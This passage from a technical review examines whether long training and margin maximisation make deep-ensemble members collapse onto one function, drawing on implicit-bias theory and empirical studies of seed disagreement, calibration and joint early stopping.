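An ensemble of five would usually contain at least one dissenting member at margin 2 but almost never at margin 10, even though the training examples contained no information about the second input. If the true label at (1, 3) depends on that input, the members' agreement is unjustified.

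The last column also shows that predictions converge much faster than weights. From 150 to 22,000 steps, an increase by a factor of about 145, the mutual information falls by a factor of about 137, close to the predicted $1/t$ rate. The member with $w_2 = 1$ still points 5.7 degrees away from the maximum-margin direction at margin 10. Halving that angle requires a margin of 20, or about 485 million steps.

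At the test point (0, 3), the logit stays at $3w_2$ throughout training. About half the members of a large ensemble therefore always vote each way, and their disagreement correctly shows that the data don't determine the answer. Both test points have the same value of the unknown input, but (1, 3) also has a familiar feature, whose weight grows until its contribution to the logit far exceeds that of the random weight.

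The result depends on the size of the starting weights. If $w_2$ had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, 37% of members would still vote − at margin 10. Reducing that share to 4.8% would take a margin of 50 and about $5\times10^{21}$ steps. *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization* (2026) studies linear classifiers that start from large weights, which go through a period of correction before the margin grows.

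This agreement is harmful when the shared answer is wrong. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least in proportion to $\log t$. Every member of an ensemble of linear classifiers eventually makes that mistake with increasing confidence, so disagreement between members cannot reveal it. For example, if the true label at (1, 3) is −, the negative log-likelihood of the two members in the last column, averaged as an ensemble, rises from 1.0 at margin 2 to 7.7 at margin 10.

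Soudry and colleagues found a similar rise in loss when they trained a single convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The network grew more confident in its wrong answers, but an experiment with one network cannot show whether networks trained from different seeds give the same wrong answers.

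### What scale alone does to mutual information

Overtraining usually changes both the direction of the weights and the overall size of the logits. The size has an effect of its own on mutual information, even if no member changes its decision. Consider two members and two classes, and multiply both logits by 5:

| Logits of the two members | Mutual information | After multiplying both logits by 5 |
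|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Multiplying the logits by a larger scale makes each member more certain, so the average entropy of the members approaches zero. The mutual information then approaches the entropy of the votes, which is 0.69 nats for an even split between two classes and zero for a unanimous vote. A larger scale therefore exaggerates disagreement when members choose different classes and hides it when they choose the same class with different confidence.

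A fall in mutual information during training therefore doesn't by itself show that the members' functions have become more alike. Counting votes avoids this problem, because multiplying a member's logits by a positive number never changes its vote. In the two-input example, the share of members voting − at (1, 3) falls from 25% to 0.04%, which a change in scale alone can't explain. The shared part of the logit has grown relative to the part that differs between members.

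### Near-maximal margins in linear models

In a linear model, any training method that reaches nearly the largest normalised margin, not just gradient descent, must find nearly the same classifier. If two different unit vectors both had the largest margin, their average would have at least that margin and a length below 1. Rescaling the average to length 1 would give a larger margin, which is a contradiction.

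Dohmatob (2020), in *Implicit bias of any algorithm*, turns this uniqueness into a bound. Let $\gamma(w)$ be the margin of a separating unit vector $w$, and let $\gamma_{\text{opt}}$ be the largest possible margin, which the vector $w_{\text{opt}}$ attains. Then

$$\|w-w_{\text{opt}}\| \le 2\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_{\text{opt}}-\gamma(w)}{\gamma_{\text{opt}}}}.$$

Dohmatob calls the factor 2 tight, but the distance in the example is only $\sqrt2$, and a direct calculation improves the factor to $\sqrt2$. The vector $\gamma_{\text{opt}}w_{\text{opt}}$ is a weighted average of the support vectors, and $w$ gives each of them a margin of at least $\gamma(w)$, so the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $w_{\text{opt}}$ is at least $\gamma(w)/\gamma_{\text{opt}}$. Two members that both reach 99% of the largest margin are each within about 8 degrees of $w_{\text{opt}}$, and so within about 16 degrees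 of each other. At 50% of the largest margin, the bound allows each member to be up to 60 degrees from $w_{\text{opt}}$.

Elizabeth Gardner's work of 1988 concerns typical solutions, where Dohmatob's bound covers the worst case. She considered a perceptron, which is a linear classifier, with $N$ weights and random training patterns, and calculated what volume of weight vectors classifies all the patterns with a margin of at least $\kappa$. In her units the weight vector has length $\sqrt N$, and the margin is the weighted sum of the inputs divided by $\sqrt N$. For large $N$, the greatest number of patterns per weight that the perceptron can store at this margin is

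$$\alpha_c(\kappa) = \left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(z+\kappa)^2\,dz\right]^{-1}.$$

The formula gives 2 patterns per weight at margin 0 and about 0.52 at margin 1. With fewer patterns, many weight vectors meet the requirement, and two typical solutions have a cosine similarity below 1. As the required margin approaches the largest attainable margin, their similarity approaches 1 and the solutions shrink to a single direction. *Lecture notes perceptrons* (Lucibello and Malatesta, 2025) presents the calculation and its geometric meaning.

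The calculation counts all solutions equally and does not involve training, so the shrinkage comes from the margin requirement. But the calculation relies on a simple geometry. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) notes that the set of solutions is convex in this model and calls it "a rather simple case".

Deep networks lack this convexity. For example, the networks with weights (2, −1, 3, 1) and (−1, 2, 1, 3) differ only in the order of their hidden units, and both output 1 at $x = -1$. The network with their average weights, (0.5, 0.5, 2, 2), outputs 0 there. The average of two solutions may therefore not be a solution, so the proof of uniqueness doesn't apply to deep networks.

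### How small the loss must become

Even when theory identifies the limit, ordinary training may stop far from it. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, measured the distance in diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse in full. Such a network computes a linear function of its inputs, but each effective weight is a difference of powers,

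$$w_i = u_{+,i}^D - u_{-,i}^D,$$

where $D$ is the number of layers. All the $u$'s start at the same value $\alpha$, so every effective weight starts at zero whatever the value of $\alpha$. The scale $\alpha$ affects only how the network learns.

The result depends on how small the training loss $\epsilon$ becomes relative to $\alpha$. While $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ is much smaller than $\alpha^D$, the network stays in the lazy regime and approaches the classifier with the largest margin for a given Euclidean length of $w$. Once $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ is much larger than $\alpha^D$, it approaches the classifier with the largest margin for a given $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute weights). In between, the network follows a path between the two classifiers. The last two results require that the same data points remain the support vectors, which does not hold for every data set.

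The two limits can assign opposite labels to the same input. Suppose the training points are (2, 1) with label + and (−2, −1) with label −. The Euclidean limit has direction (2, 1) and labels the new input (−1, 3) as +, since −2 + 3 = 1. The $\ell_1$ limit puts all its weight on the stronger feature, so it has direction (1, 0) and labels the same input as −. The members of an ensemble might therefore all agree on one label at a moderate loss and on the other at a much smaller loss.

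Reaching the final limit can require an extremely small training loss. In a simulation with three training points, two layers and $\alpha = 100$, the network left the lazy regime only when the loss fell to about $10^{-8700}$, and it came close to the final limit only at about $10^{-4{,}000{,}000}$. Even with $\alpha = 1$, the required loss was about $10^{-434}$. The convolutional network of Soudry and colleagues reached a training loss of $3\times10^{-5}$ after 4,000 passes through the training data. With more layers or a smaller initialization, the loss doesn't need to be as small, though a very small initialization also slows the beginning of training. Moroshko and colleagues conclude that neither limit describes training at realistic settings.

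Training can reach much smaller losses with larger learning rates. Lyu and Li trained a network on handwritten digits with a learning rate that grew as the loss shrank, and after 9,000 passes the loss was below $10^{-800}$. After 10,000 passes the normalised margin was about 0.0012, compared with 0.00018 for a constant learning rate. In the two-input example, if each gradient is divided by the current loss, the margin reaches 10 after 11 steps instead of 22,000. For linear classifiers, *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) cites proofs that the distance from the largest margin after $t$ steps falls as $1/t$ with normalised gradients and as $\log t/t^2$ with accelerated methods, compared with $1/\log t$ for plain gradient descent. The number of training steps is therefore a poor measure of how far members have moved towards agreement.

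### When several solutions share the largest margin

Moroshko and colleagues also include a data set on which several directions share the largest $\ell_1$ margin. On that data set, the starting weights determine which direction the network approaches, even in the limit. In a small example constructed to show what this means for an ensemble, the logit for class A is $u_1^2x_1 + u_2^2x_2$, which is a two-layer diagonal network without the negative terms. The network trains on (1, 1) with label A and (−1, −1) with label B, the same points on which extra training brought two linear members together.

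The margin is $u_1^2 + u_2^2$ at both training points. Each gradient step multiplies $u_1$ and $u_2$ by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. The margin also equals the squared length of the weight vector, so the normalised margin is 1 for every choice of weights, and no network of this form can do better. Suppose one member starts at $(u_1, u_2) = (2, 1)$ and another at (1, 2). Their predictions at the new input (1, −1/3) develop as follows:

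| Training margin | Logits of the two members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.67 and −0.33 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 11 and −1 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 36.7 and −3.3 | 0.62 |

In the linear model, raising the margin from 3 to 15 reduced the mutual information at this input from 0.28 to 0.015. Here overtraining raises the mutual information towards its maximum of 0.69, although both members have the largest normalised margin throughout. Their votes never change, so the increase comes entirely from scale. The two models can represent many of the same linear classifiers, but the same classifier can have weights of a different length in each, and only the linear model has a unique maximum-margin direction on these data.

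### Deep homogeneous networks

The most general theorem about margins in deep networks is due to Lyu and Li. It covers homogeneous networks, those whose output scales with the $L$-th power of the weights, as the normalised margin requires. It applies once the training loss has fallen so low that the network must classify every example correctly. Lyu and Li then track a smoothed version of the normalised margin. If the loss is the sum of $e^{-m}$ over the examples, the smoothed margin is

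$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\ln(1/\mathcal L)}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and $\|\theta\|$ is the length of the weight vector. From then on $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases, and it rises strictly whenever the direction of the weights changes. As the weights grow, the gap between the smoothed and the actual normalised margin disappears. The length of the weight vector grows as $(\log t)^{1/L}$, more slowly in deeper networks. Similar results hold for cross-entropy. The proofs cover ReLU networks only for training in infinitely small steps, and they exclude bias terms.

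The theorem guarantees less about where the weights end up. Any direction they keep returning to satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for finding the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. These conditions require the weight vector to be a sum, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients of the smallest margins. In a linear model only the classifier with the largest margin satisfies them, but in a deep network other points can too. Lyu and Li remark that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent misses the largest margin. They also construct a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction of the weights circles forever.

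For ReLU networks, *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) proves a slightly stronger result about each layer taken separately. If all units in the layer and above it receive non-zero inputs at the limit, no small change to that layer alone can improve the solution, though a larger one might. Two seeds can therefore reach different solutions that are both locally optimal in this sense.

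A corollary by Lyu and Li shows that the limit of each trained network is a maximum-margin classifier in a linear model whose features are the network's own gradients at that limit. Members of a linear ensemble all have the same features and therefore the same maximum-margin classifier, but members of a deep ensemble learn their own features, so their predictions can differ even when each has the maximum margin for its features.

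Soudry and colleagues show that if only one layer of a deep network trains, the loss goes to zero, and the ReLU units eventually stop switching on and off, then that layer converges to the maximum-margin solution given the other layers. Several such runs with the same fixed layers would reach the same solution only if their ReLU units also settled into the same on-off pattern. This condition isn't needed when only the last layer trains, because its inputs don't change. An ensemble whose members differ only in the last layer's seed therefore has the same weakness as a linear ensemble. If the members have different hidden layers, each has a different maximum-margin problem.

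A growing margin thus doesn't imply functional collapse in deep networks. Collapse is still possible, because different KKT points may compute similar functions, and the theorems don't establish how many different functions gradient descent reaches from typical random seeds.

### Infinitely wide two-layer networks

For networks with one hidden layer and infinite width, the limit can be a global optimum. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) describes such a network by the distribution of its hidden units instead of a list of weights. This makes the margin problem convex. Its solution is the function with the largest margin among those whose variation norm, a measure of the total strength of the hidden units, is at most 1.

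In their main theorem, Chizat and Bach prove that gradient descent in infinitely small steps reaches a global solution of this problem if the initial units point in every direction and training converges. They assume this convergence and call its proof an open question. The theorem also requires smooth hidden units, which excludes ordinary ReLU units. For ReLU units, they give a partial result under a condition they describe as probably too strong. They do not derive a rate of convergence.

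The theorem gives little support to the idea that margin causes agreement, because infinitely wide feature-learning members agree from the first step, while their margins are still small. It only identifies the function they all reach.

At large finite widths, the theorem implies that all members approach the largest possible margin. Their functions may still differ, because several solutions to a convex problem can attain the same best value. In the diagonal network, for example, every ratio of the two weights gave the same margin. Initialization can also have a permanent effect. Chizat and Bach note that if all hidden units begin with identical weights, they remain identical, and such a network usually cannot reach the global optimum.

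Training only the output layer leads to a different maximum-margin classifier, the solution of a kernel support vector machine. This solution is unique for a given set of hidden units, and as the number of random units grows, the problem approaches one that does not depend on the seed. Width therefore gives the members nearly the same features, and training to a large margin leads them to the same classifier on those features.

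Chizat and Bach also simulated a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units and very large starting weights (standard deviation 40). As in the diagonal networks of Moroshko and colleagues, it first approached the maximum-margin classifier of the neural tangent kernel and later moved to the one with the largest margin for its variation norm. The decision boundary changed between the two stages. Chizat and Bach did not compare different seeds at each stage, so the simulation does not show how much an ensemble would have disagreed during training.

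### The optimiser changes the limit

All the limits so far come from gradient descent, and other optimisers can lead to different ones. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports from earlier work that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, keeps the Euclidean limit for linear classifiers at any batch size. For Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size of each weight separately, the limit depends on a small constant that prevents division by zero in its formula. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* summarises proofs that Adam approaches the Euclidean maximum-margin direction when this constant stays fixed and positive. Without the constant, it approaches the largest margin for a given size of the largest weight, called the max-norm margin.

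In the earlier example, the training points are (2, 1) with label + and (−2, −1) with label −. Gradient descent approaches the direction (2, 1), and Adam without the constant approaches (1, 1). At the new input (−1, 1.5), these directions give logits proportional to −0.5 and 0.5 respectively. After enough training, the members of an ensemble trained with gradient descent would all predict −, and those of an ensemble trained with this form of Adam would all predict +. Measured epistemic uncertainty would be almost zero in both ensembles, but the members would agree because of the optimiser rather than the data.

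The direction Adam converges to can also depend on the batch size. In experiments on random Gaussian data, *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* finds that Adam converges to the max-norm direction when each step uses the full data set, but to a direction closer to the Euclidean one when each step uses a single example. *Watch Your Step* (2026) links Adam's preference for large margins to the learning-rate schedule. For Muon, an optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix, the limit depends on the spectral norm, which measures how much the matrix can stretch an input. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) cites a proof of this for an exact version of Muon and examines when Muon loses the property.

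An optimiser may also preserve differences between seeds. Soudry and colleagues cite follow-up work on AdaGrad, another method that adapts the step size of each weight. In that work, the limiting direction can depend on the starting point and the step size. With such an optimiser, even linear classifiers trained on the same separable data may converge to different directions.

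## Measurements of how much trained members differ

Theory doesn't settle how much the trained members of a deep ensemble differ, so several groups have trained many networks from different seeds and compared their predictions. They found that the predictions of networks of practical size vary considerably from seed to seed, but that the networks also make many of the same mistakes.

### Independent seeds and samples around one solution

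Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, asked why deep ensembles tend to beat approximate Bayesian methods, especially on shifted data. Many of those methods start from one trained network and describe the weights near it. Fort and colleagues suspected that networks with nearby weights compute nearly the same function, while networks trained from independent seeds compute different functions.

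They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: a small one with 64% test accuracy, a medium one with 71%, and a ResNet-20 (a deeper design with shortcuts that skip layers) with 90%. For each pair of runs, they computed the cosine similarity of the weights and the fraction of images on which the predicted labels differed. Weights from different seeds were almost orthogonal. Differences in the order of the hidden units could explain that, but the predicted labels also differed, and by much more than between checkpoints saved at different stages of one run.

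Fort and colleagues then sampled new networks around each trained network by moving its weights in random directions, applying dropout, or drawing from a Gaussian fitted to the weights from the last part of training. The new weights could be far from the original ones, yet the predictions stayed close to the original network's. The contrast with independently trained networks was also clear when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown pictures of house numbers, which are unlike their training data. The table gives the divergence of five networks' predictions from their average, which equals the mutual information up to a constant factor.

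| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Independent seeds | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| One training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian along five main directions | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with each weight drawn separately | 0.034 |

The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Both contributed to the differences between members, but the starting weights contributed more. The order of the data mattered more at higher learning rates.

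Networks with similar loss can compute different functions. Fort and colleagues connected two independent solutions by a curved path through weight space along which the loss stayed low. The predictions changed along the path even though accuracy stayed nearly constant.

### Judging disagreement against the error rate

Two accurate networks can't disagree on many inputs. They can give different labels only where at least one of them is wrong, so if both have error rate $\epsilon$, they disagree on at most $2\epsilon$ of the inputs. This limit is 20% for two networks with 90% accuracy and 2% for two with 99%. Fort and colleagues therefore divide the disagreement by the error rate and plot the result against accuracy.

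They also calculate what the disagreement would be if the two networks made their mistakes independently. With accuracies $a$ and $a^*$ and $C$ classes, it is

$$d = (1-a^*)\,a + (1-a)\,a^* + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

The last term counts the inputs that both networks get wrong in different ways. At 90% accuracy and ten classes, $d$ is 18.9%, or 1.89 times the error rate. Networks trained from independent seeds stayed below this level in every comparison, presumably because some images are hard for every network.

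At the other extreme is a copy of a network with some of its predicted labels changed at random. Such a copy can disagree with the original only by becoming less accurate. If the original is 90% accurate, changing 11% of its labels lowers the accuracy to 80%. Networks sampled around one solution showed a similar trade-off, while networks trained from independent seeds disagreed more at the same accuracy. This gap was wider for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet than in the easier tests.

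Laurent and colleagues measured disagreement as mutual information. On familiar images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it was 2.12 for a Laplace approximation around one ResNet-18 and 0.45 for a deep ensemble of ten. Most of the extra disagreement probably came from bad predictions, since the Laplace approximation was only 29.7% accurate and the ensemble was 65.4% accurate. On CIFAR-100 the accuracies were closer, at 70.7% and 75.9%. The Laplace approximation still had slightly more mutual information on familiar images (0.31 against 0.27), but less on images of house numbers (0.71 against 0.90). So samples around one solution don't always differ less than networks trained from independent seeds.

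The ratio of disagreement to error also puts a lower limit on how many mistakes two networks share. An input on which one network errs adds one to their combined count of errors and one to the count of disagreements. If both err, the input adds two errors but at most one disagreement. It follows that

$$P(\text{both wrong}) \ge \epsilon - \frac{d}{2}.$$

If the disagreement rate equals the error rate, the second network is wrong on at least half of the inputs that the first gets wrong. If the disagreement rate is a tenth of the error rate, the second network is wrong on at least 95% of those inputs. With two classes, the shares are exactly half and 95%.

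### Disagreement close to the test error

In 2020 Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of networks on separate data sets and found that the disagreement between them nearly equalled their test error, although any value from zero to twice the error was possible. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two networks trained on the same data disagree almost as much, though one would expect them to disagree much less.

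Their networks fitted the training data perfectly or nearly so. In one experiment, they trained 100 ResNet-18s on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for each source of variation:

| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 1.04 |
| Training images only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 1.04 |
| Starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.91 |
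| Order of the data only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.90 |

Ordinary ensemble members train on the same images, which lowered their disagreement here by only about an eighth. By the inequality above, two networks with different starting weights still shared at least 54% of their mistakes. Across other architectures, and on CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers, the test error of networks trained on the same data was typically 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement. Disagreement also tracked small changes in test error when Jiang and colleagues varied the width, depth or batch size.

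These results rule out the simplest worry about overtraining, that all networks with a near-perfect fit compute the same function regardless of seed. They don't show how much the same networks would differ at a much larger margin.

Jiang and colleagues explain the equality by calibration. They treat the share of members that vote for a class as the ensemble's probability for it. If the ensemble is calibrated, the true labels are distributed like the votes of one more member, so a member disagrees with the label as often as it disagrees with another member. For example, with two classes, take all inputs on which 80% of members vote for A. Two random members disagree on these inputs with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Calibration means that 80% of the inputs belong to A, and 20% of members get those wrong. The other 20% belong to B, and 80% of members get those wrong. The average error is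 therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, the same as the disagreement.

The argument works for groups of inputs, not for each input separately. Nakkiran and Bansal had found many inputs with more disagreement than error and many with less, and these differences roughly cancelled out. The theorem also concerns an average over seeds, and Jiang and colleagues cannot fully explain why a single pair of networks usually comes close to that average.

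When calibration is imperfect, the theorem bounds the gap:

$$\big|\,\mathbb E[\text{disagreement}] - \mathbb E[\text{test error}]\,\big| \le \text{CACE},$$

where CACE, the class-aggregated calibration error, compares vote shares with observed frequencies over all classes together. For networks that differed only in their starting weights, the gap was 0.030 and the CACE was 0.098.

The bound also makes the ratio a useful measure of collapse, because the votes must be badly calibrated if disagreement is far below the test error. In the two-input example, if the true label at (1, 3) is −, this happens to the linear classifiers at large margins, because nearly all of them agree on the wrong label.

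### Where the equality fails

Jiang and colleagues also tested shifted data with PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained on one style and tested on the others. Disagreement stayed close to test error for many pairs of styles, but even with networks pretrained on ImageNet, it did not in three cases: from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, and from sketches to photographs. Pretraining often brought disagreement and test error closer together under shift. This surprised Jiang and colleagues, who had expected members with shared pretrained features to disagree rarely.

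Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the explanation depends on calibration, which nobody can check without labels. Anyone who has the labels can compute the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this but suggest that calibration may be safe to assume on familiar data.

Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They began with the inputs on which the members disagreed least and gradually added those with more disagreement. Three measures of calibration error grew as they did so, both on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same classes. The errors were larger on CINIC-10. Calibration is therefore weakest on the inputs where an estimate of the error would be most useful.

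However, the gap between disagreement and test error levelled off, and test error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The empirical pattern seems better supported than the theory offered for it, and Kirsch and Gal conclude that the calibration measures do not explain the pattern.

They also object that disagreement between labels measures total uncertainty, including noise in the data. If $\bar p_k$ is the ensemble's probability for class $k$, the expected disagreement between two labels drawn from the ensemble is $1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2$. This depends only on the averaged prediction, so a single network with the same probabilities would get the same value. A close match between disagreement and test error is therefore not evidence that the ensemble has measured its epistemic uncertainty correctly.

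### Searches for functional collapse

Laurent and colleagues looked for collapse among 1,000 ResNet-18s trained independently on CIFAR-100. They computed the mutual information of pairs of networks, averaged over the test images. Because the values varied very little from pair to pair, they conclude that training two similar networks is extremely unlikely.

Low variation alone would not justify that conclusion, because a set of networks that had all collapsed onto one function would show it too. The level of disagreement must also be well above zero, as it was in the ten-member ensemble, which had a mutual information of 0.27 on CIFAR-100 and 0.90 on house numbers. Together these figures are good evidence against collapse in this architecture under the training that Laurent and colleagues used.

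Laurent and colleagues found that the mutual information varied much more for OptuNet, a network with only 392 weights trained on handwritten digits, and a noticeable share of pairs had less than half the expected value. They see a high chance of functional collapse in small networks and attribute it to the simpler set of solutions. This reading seems a little strong, since two networks with half the usual mutual information can still compute different functions. But the results suggest that a small architecture can bring members closer together without any change in their margins.

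For ResNet-18, how much a pair disagreed on familiar images barely predicted how much it disagreed on unfamiliar ones. Laurent and colleagues found no significant correlation between disagreement on CIFAR-100 and on house numbers, and a correlation of only 0.06 between Tiny ImageNet and a set of texture photographs. This is probably partly because disagreement on familiar images varied little from pair to pair, which left little to base a prediction on. Still, the ordinary test set could not have been used to identify the pairs that disagreed most on house numbers. The match between disagreement and test error on familiar data likewise gives no assurance about unfamiliar inputs.

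### Accuracy, training settings and spread

More accurate networks might be more alike, since fewer functions reach a high accuracy. In *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*, Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022) tested whether this explains why some training settings produce less variation between seeds than others. They trained small convolutional networks on four sets of images: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers, and CIFAR-10 without the frogs. They used seven learning rates and seven batch sizes, with ten seeds for each setting, and stopped every run at a test accuracy that all the settings could reach.

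The spread of the predictions differed even though the accuracy was the same. Lower learning rates and larger batches generally went with less spread, both on ordinary test images and on altered ones, such as pixelated or recoloured copies, though the effect of batch size was inconsistent on handwritten digits. Comparing training settings can therefore show a link between spread on familiar data and spread on shifted data that Laurent and colleagues did not find across pairs trained in the same way.

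Heljakka and colleagues also let the runs continue and compared them at the highest accuracy that at least five of the ten seeds reached. The settings with less spread were not the ones with higher accuracy. This is evidence that accuracy did not cause the differences in spread between settings, but it does not show how the spread changes as one network trains for longer.

They also compared the networks' internal activity, using a method that first finds the best linear match between two layers. They ran this test on the 1,000 images on which the predictions varied least. Across training settings, the internal differences on those images tracked the spread of predictions over the whole data set, but the small spread of predictions remaining on those images did not. Members can evidently agree on a sample of inputs while processing them differently, and the difference may affect their predictions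 only on other inputs.

Runs with low and high learning rates can reach the same accuracy on test images but differ in training margin, weight norm and number of steps. The smaller spread at low learning rates could come from any of these differences, or from the reduced noise in each step. To isolate the effect of the margin, one would have to follow the same seeds through a longer training run and measure margin and disagreement together, with the other settings held fixed.

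## Experiments that vary how long members are trained

If growing margins make the members of a deep ensemble agree more, very long training should make the ensemble's uncertainty estimates worse. In *On the reversed bias-variance tradeoff in deep ensembles*, Kobayashi, von Oswald and Grewe (2021) report that when they gave each member far more weights than it needed to fit the training data, the ensemble's test loss rose, and its calibration and detection of out-of-distribution inputs got worse. A larger training budget had the same effect, so they suggest that deep ensembles can benefit from early stopping, which means ending training once the loss on held-out examples stops improving.

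Single networks usually behave differently as they grow. Their test error often rises near the size at which they can only just fit the training data, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Kobayashi and colleagues studied networks far past that size, where larger networks typically perform better. They also conclude that averages of finite-width networks do better on these measures than the neural tangent kernel limit. Because extra width can reduce disagreement by itself, their result on the training budget is more directly relevant to margins than their result on size.

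The evidence is preliminary. Kobayashi and colleagues presented it as a poster at a workshop whose organisers limited the main text to four pages (*Author Instructions*) and do not count the papers as workshop proceedings (*Accepted Papers*).

Test loss may also rise because the members grow more confident in mistakes they already share, or because they come to share more mistakes. Only the second means they disagree less. Worse detection of out-of-distribution inputs doesn't prove that they disagree less either, because scaling up the logits can by itself change how the uncertainty score ranks inputs.

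### Stopping members separately or together

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared two rules for when to stop training. Under the individual rule, each member stops when its own negative log-likelihood (NLL) on a validation set (examples kept out of training) has not improved for ten passes through the data. Under the joint rule, all members stop together when the NLL of their averaged prediction has not improved for ten passes.

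Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested both rules on four tasks. Ensembles of four Wide ResNets classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and ensembles of four small graph networks classified chemical compounds. Ensembles of eight fully connected networks predicted forest types from tables of map data, and ensembles of eight recurrent networks sorted news articles by topic. They trained all members with Adam and without weight decay, and repeated the experiment with 10 seeds, or 50 for the graph networks.

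Under the joint rule, members trained for longer and the ensembles had lower error and NLL. Ensemble calibration improved on three tasks and stayed about the same for the graph networks. The average member became more accurate, but its NLL and calibration generally got worse, so the members had trained past the point that was best for each of them alone.

With the longer training, mutual information was lower for the fully connected networks, higher for the recurrent ones and about the same for the other two. These experiments therefore don't support a general rule that more training reduces disagreement, at least over the modest range of training that a stopping rule allows. A standard Wide ResNet ensemble in the same study stopped after about 45 passes, and its members still disagreed considerably, with a mutual information of 0.086 and a predictive entropy of 0.182.

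The joint rule requires validation examples that no member has trained on. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tried giving each member its own validation set, which lets the other members train on those examples but rules out testing the whole ensemble. This arrangement consistently did worst. A compromise, in which neighbouring members share half of their validation examples, helped when validation sets were large and training data would otherwise have been scarce.

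### Why the ensemble's best stopping point is later but finite

For an input with true class $y$, the NLL of an ensemble is the average NLL of its members minus the gain from averaging:

$$L_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m L_m - D, \qquad D = \ln \bar p_y - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln p_{m,y},$$

where $L_m = -\ln p_{m,y}$ is the loss of member $m$. The gain $D$ is called the ambiguity. At the point where the members' average loss stops falling, its slope is zero, so the slope of the ensemble's loss is minus the slope of $D$. If the ambiguity is still rising there, the ensemble gains from further training. If it is already falling, the ensemble should have stopped earlier.

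Ambiguity can rise without the members' functions moving apart. For example, an invented ensemble of two members classifies 100 test inputs into two classes. Both members are right on 80 inputs, exactly one is right on 16, and both are wrong on 4. Each member is right on 88 inputs and always gives its preferred class the same probability $c$. In this example, longer training raises $c$ but changes no votes.

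| Confidence $c$ | Average NLL of a member | NLL of the ensemble | Mutual information where the members split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.367 | 0.298 | 0.33 |
| 0.952 | 0.408 | 0.272 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.561 | 0.303 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 | 0.830 | 0.388 | 0.69 |

A member's loss is lowest when its confidence equals its accuracy, 0.88. The ensemble's loss is lowest at 0.952, because the members are right on 80 of the 84 inputs where they agree. On the 16 inputs where they split, the average stays at 0.5 however confident they become, so overconfidence doesn't increase the ensemble's loss there. On the 4 inputs that both get wrong, averaging doesn't help, and the loss keeps growing with confidence. At 0.999, the ensemble's total loss is higher than it was at 0.88.

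The two studies are therefore compatible. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared the best stopping point for members with the best one for the ensemble, which corresponds to moving from the first row of the table to the second. The decline that Kobayashi and colleagues report corresponds to moving further down. The best stopping point is finite as long as the members share some mistakes, and measurements of independently trained networks suggest that they share many.

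A separate experiment by Fredsgaard and Schmidt also suggests that an ensemble can train for too long. They trained without weight decay for a fixed 100 passes through the data, or 200 for the graph networks. For three types of network, the NLL was worse than that of ensembles that stopped jointly, with 5% of the data held out for validation: 0.247 against 0.223 for the Wide ResNets, 0.328 against 0.241 for the recurrent networks and 0.741 against 0.473 for the graph networks. The fixed schedule did slightly better for the fully connected networks, at 0.082 against 0.085. The comparison is rough because the fixed schedule used a different optimiser and different learning rates.

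Longer training could also change the votes. Suppose the members of the invented ensemble come to agree on half of the 16 split inputs, and are right on 4 of these and wrong on 4. Each member still has 88% accuracy, but at $c = 0.952$ the ensemble's NLL rises from 0.272 to 0.340. If they come to agree on all 16, right on 8 and wrong on 8, the NLL is 0.408, the same as a single member's. The ensemble's best confidence also falls, from 0.952 to 0.913 and then to 0.88. If the members had collapsed onto one function, the ensemble would have the same best stopping point as each member. The joint rule allowed longer training, which is a sign that the members had not collapsed.

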